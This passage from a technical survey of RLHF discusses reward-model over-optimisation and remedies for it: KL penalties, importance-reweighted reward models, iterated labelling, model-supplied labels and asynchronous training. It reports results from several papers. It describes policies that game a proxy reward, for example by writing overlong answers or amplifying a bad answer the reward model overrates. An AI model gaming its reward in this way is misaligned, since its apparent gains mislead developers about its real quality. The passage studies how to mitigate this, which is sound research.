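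Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of these policies, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

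Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

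s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy may move, and the second holds because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Moving the policy further than about log(pM) therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many labels raises that distance by only 2.3 nats.

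Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. The highest true reward grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their theory also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. Labels on the answers of an improving policy break that assumption, so they may be more useful than the formula suggests.

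### What a KL penalty prevents

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

R(y) − τ · log(π(y)/π_start(y))

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(R(y)/τ)

The penalty keeps the policy close to answers that the reward model saw in training but doesn't correct any of the scores. Suppose the starting model gives some bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by one point while scoring all other answers equally. With τ = 0.1, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy gives it 2% of the time. With τ = 0.05, the factor is e^20, and the policy gives almost no other answer. Halving τ can therefore make a harmless, moderate error ruinous, and the developer doesn't know the size of the error in advance.

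In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy's score but didn't change the true reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Reinforcement learning reached the same true reward as best-of-n sampling only at a much larger KL divergence, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

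PPO's clip restrains each update separately, so many small updates can still carry the policy far from the answers that people labelled.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance sampling can shift the reward model's attention towards the current policy's answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with the loss

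average of w · [−log σ(R(winner) − R(loser))]

w = [π_now(winner) · π_now(loser)] / [π_start(winner) · π_start(loser)]

If people's preferences have not changed, the probability that they prefer the winning answer is the same in the numerator and denominator of the importance weight, so it cancels. Reweighting requires no new answers or labels.

In the length example, the weights are 1/3 for pairs below 200 words and 7 for pairs above. The weighted data are then 30% short and 70% long, and the reward model learns "shorter is better", which is right for 70% of the current policy's pairs. A reward model that could represent both rules would learn them from enough unweighted data. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit people's preferences on all pairs, because it shifts the errors to pairs that the current policy produces less often.

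The method, which Ackermann and colleagues call OCRM, works in rounds:

1. The reward model trains on the labelled pairs, without weights in the first round.
2. The policy trains against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. The developer computes each pair's weight under the new policy and retrains the reward model.
4. The KL penalty now measures distance from the new policy, PPO's value network starts afresh, and the process returns to step 2.

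Ackermann and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts and on a chatbot task. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. The table gives the percentage of final answers that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before | DPO | PPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
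| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 (GRPO) | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. The gains on summaries are large, and the method added only 19% to the training time for a 1-billion-parameter model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

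It is doubtful that the weights produced these gains. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w with

(w / (0.9 + 0.1 · w))^0.001

This cannot exceed 10^0.001, or 1.0023. The weights of 1/3 and 7 become 0.9990 and 1.0015, and a reward model trained with them would still learn that longer answers are better. Weaker flattening did not help either. Without the mixture in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%.

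Moving the reference point of the KL penalty explains much of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised PPO's score to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. If each round reaches its optimum, three rounds with the same reward model and a moving reference are equivalent to one round with a third of the penalty.

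The remaining 4 points could come from retraining itself. With a different reward model in each round, the final policy is proportional to

π_start(y) · exp((R_1(y) + R_2(y) + R_3(y))/τ)

so it optimises the average of three reward models. Their errors will partly cancel if they differ, whether or not the training used weights. Ackermann and colleagues did not report a run that retrained the reward model with every weight set to 1, which would settle the question. They did use unflattened weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units. There the method came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

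Full importance weights would not work for long answers. If the policy has moved by 10 nats, a typical new answer is about e^10 times more likely than before, and a typical new pair has a weight of about e^20, or 485 million. Weights average 1 over the old pairs, so at most one old pair in 485 million can have a weight that large. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs, almost certainly none of them like those the policy now writes. If the starting model had never written more than 200 words, no weighting of its answers could show that people dislike longer ones.

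### New comparisons from the current policy

The direct remedy is iterated RLHF, in which the current policy writes new pairs of answers, people label them, the reward model trains again and the policy trains against the new version. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had few examples. They restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round.

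Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the true reward is

d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that gain (1 + log 4). The second round adds 0.69 (log 2) times the single-round gain, while the fourth adds only 0.29. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as reliable near the new policy as the first was near the starting model.

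*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, in effect a replay buffer of labels, worked far better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Unlike stored advantages, the labels stay valid as the policy changes, as they do in DAgger, because which of two answers people prefer does not depend on which policy wrote them. Old comparisons may also keep the reward model able to detect earlier faults that the policy could return to. They lose their value if people's preferences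 or the instructions to labellers change.

Pooling helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If a similar threshold applied here, only the pooled model crossed it. These results support keeping old labels, but they don't show that an old label is worth as much as a new one.

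Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy's starting point in each round. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. With other starting points, the policy kept what it had already learned but often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Fresh answers alone are not always better than a fixed dataset. Ackermann and colleagues compared PPO, trained on its own new answers, with DPO, trained on the original pairs, and each did better on three of the six tasks. In a separate test with fewer labels, the offline methods did better. Although PPO's answers were up to date, its reward model had been trained on the same old comparisons that DPO used.

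When a policy generates both answers in each pair, it also gets labels only for answers it already tends to give. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, point out that people may never see the best answer if the policy rarely produces it. Earlier methods tried to encourage exploration by training the reward model to maximise the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective. Li and colleagues prove that this has no effect on the policy. The reward model can raise the objective's value by adding the same number to every answer's score, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Their own bonus gives more weight to answers that are rare under the reference model, and it generally improved on iterated training without a bonus.

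### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several methods use a model to produce new ones. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method based on agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, another model groups those that mean the same, and an answer from the largest group is labeled better than one from any other group, though people don't necessarily prefer the most common answer. Retraining the reward model on these labels lowered the win rate on summaries from 62.9% to 57.1% for Pythia 1B and from 80.5% to 72.8% for Qwen2.5. On the chatbot task, retraining helped one model slightly and hurt the other.

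In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the policy first trains against the current reward model. The old and new versions of the policy then each answer the same new prompts, and the reward model trains on these pairs of answers, on the assumption that the new version's answer is better. As safeguards, the developer keeps the policy checkpoint that most often beats its predecessor and drops any pair in which the new answer scores more than one standard deviation below the old one.

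Both safeguards use the old reward model's scores, so they cannot detect errors in those scores. If the policy has learned to write overlong answers because the reward model rewards them, the new answer scores higher, passes the filter and becomes another example favouring longer answers. The method can only work if most of what the policy learns is a real improvement.

Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 as the final judge. The figures are win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

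| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| DPO on new answers, fixed reward model, three rounds | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, first policy update | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, second policy update | 54.1 | 38.4 |

The updated reward model accounts for only part of Mutual-Taught's good final results. It came into use after the first policy update, when Mutual-Taught was already ahead of iterated DPO's first round by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.6 points on Arena-Hard. Mutual-Taught's final lead on Arena-Hard was only 3.7 points. Between the two policy updates, answers also became 12% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 24% longer on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues updated the reward model only once, so the results do not show whether its errors would build up over many rounds.

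*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) trains a policy to judge which of two answers is better and write a critique explaining its choice. A second model, MetaRM, scores the critiques. People wrote critiques for some of the training examples. At each step, an outside language model measures how well the policy's latest critiques of those examples match the human ones. MetaRM trains on the result, then scores the policy's critiques of examples that have no human critique.

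The human critiques stay fixed, but each can be used to judge any number of new outputs, whereas a preference label applies to only two answers. A fixed version of MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one, then steadily got worse as the policy changed. The updated version stayed accurate, and the policy it trained did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example. The full method took 26% longer per step than training on correct choices alone for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

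The outside model that compares critiques can still be wrong. The one Wang and colleagues chose was right about 86% of the time in a check on 49 examples. MetaRM also has to generalise from the examples with human critiques to very different ones, and Wang and colleagues caution that it may no longer match full human supervision on those.

### When the answers are old as well

In RLHF, too, the policy may learn from stale rollouts. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies asynchronously and tested how robust different losses were to stale data. Online DPO was the most robust. It uses the reward model to label pairs of the policy's own recent answers, then applies the DPO loss. Larger policies were also more robust to old data.

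One likely reason is that the DPO loss compares two given answers, and the comparison stays valid after the policy changes. Policy-gradient training lacks this protection, and lag can make it collapse even when an exact checker supplies the rewards.

With asynchronous generation, Llama 3.1 8B trained 40% faster on an instruction-following task than with synchronous generation and reached the same final performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that further attempts to save computing time lowered performance. Asynchronous generation does not make the human labels any more recent. A faster run sooner produces answers unlike the labelled ones, so a developer who collects new comparisons on a fixed schedule would have to collect them more often.
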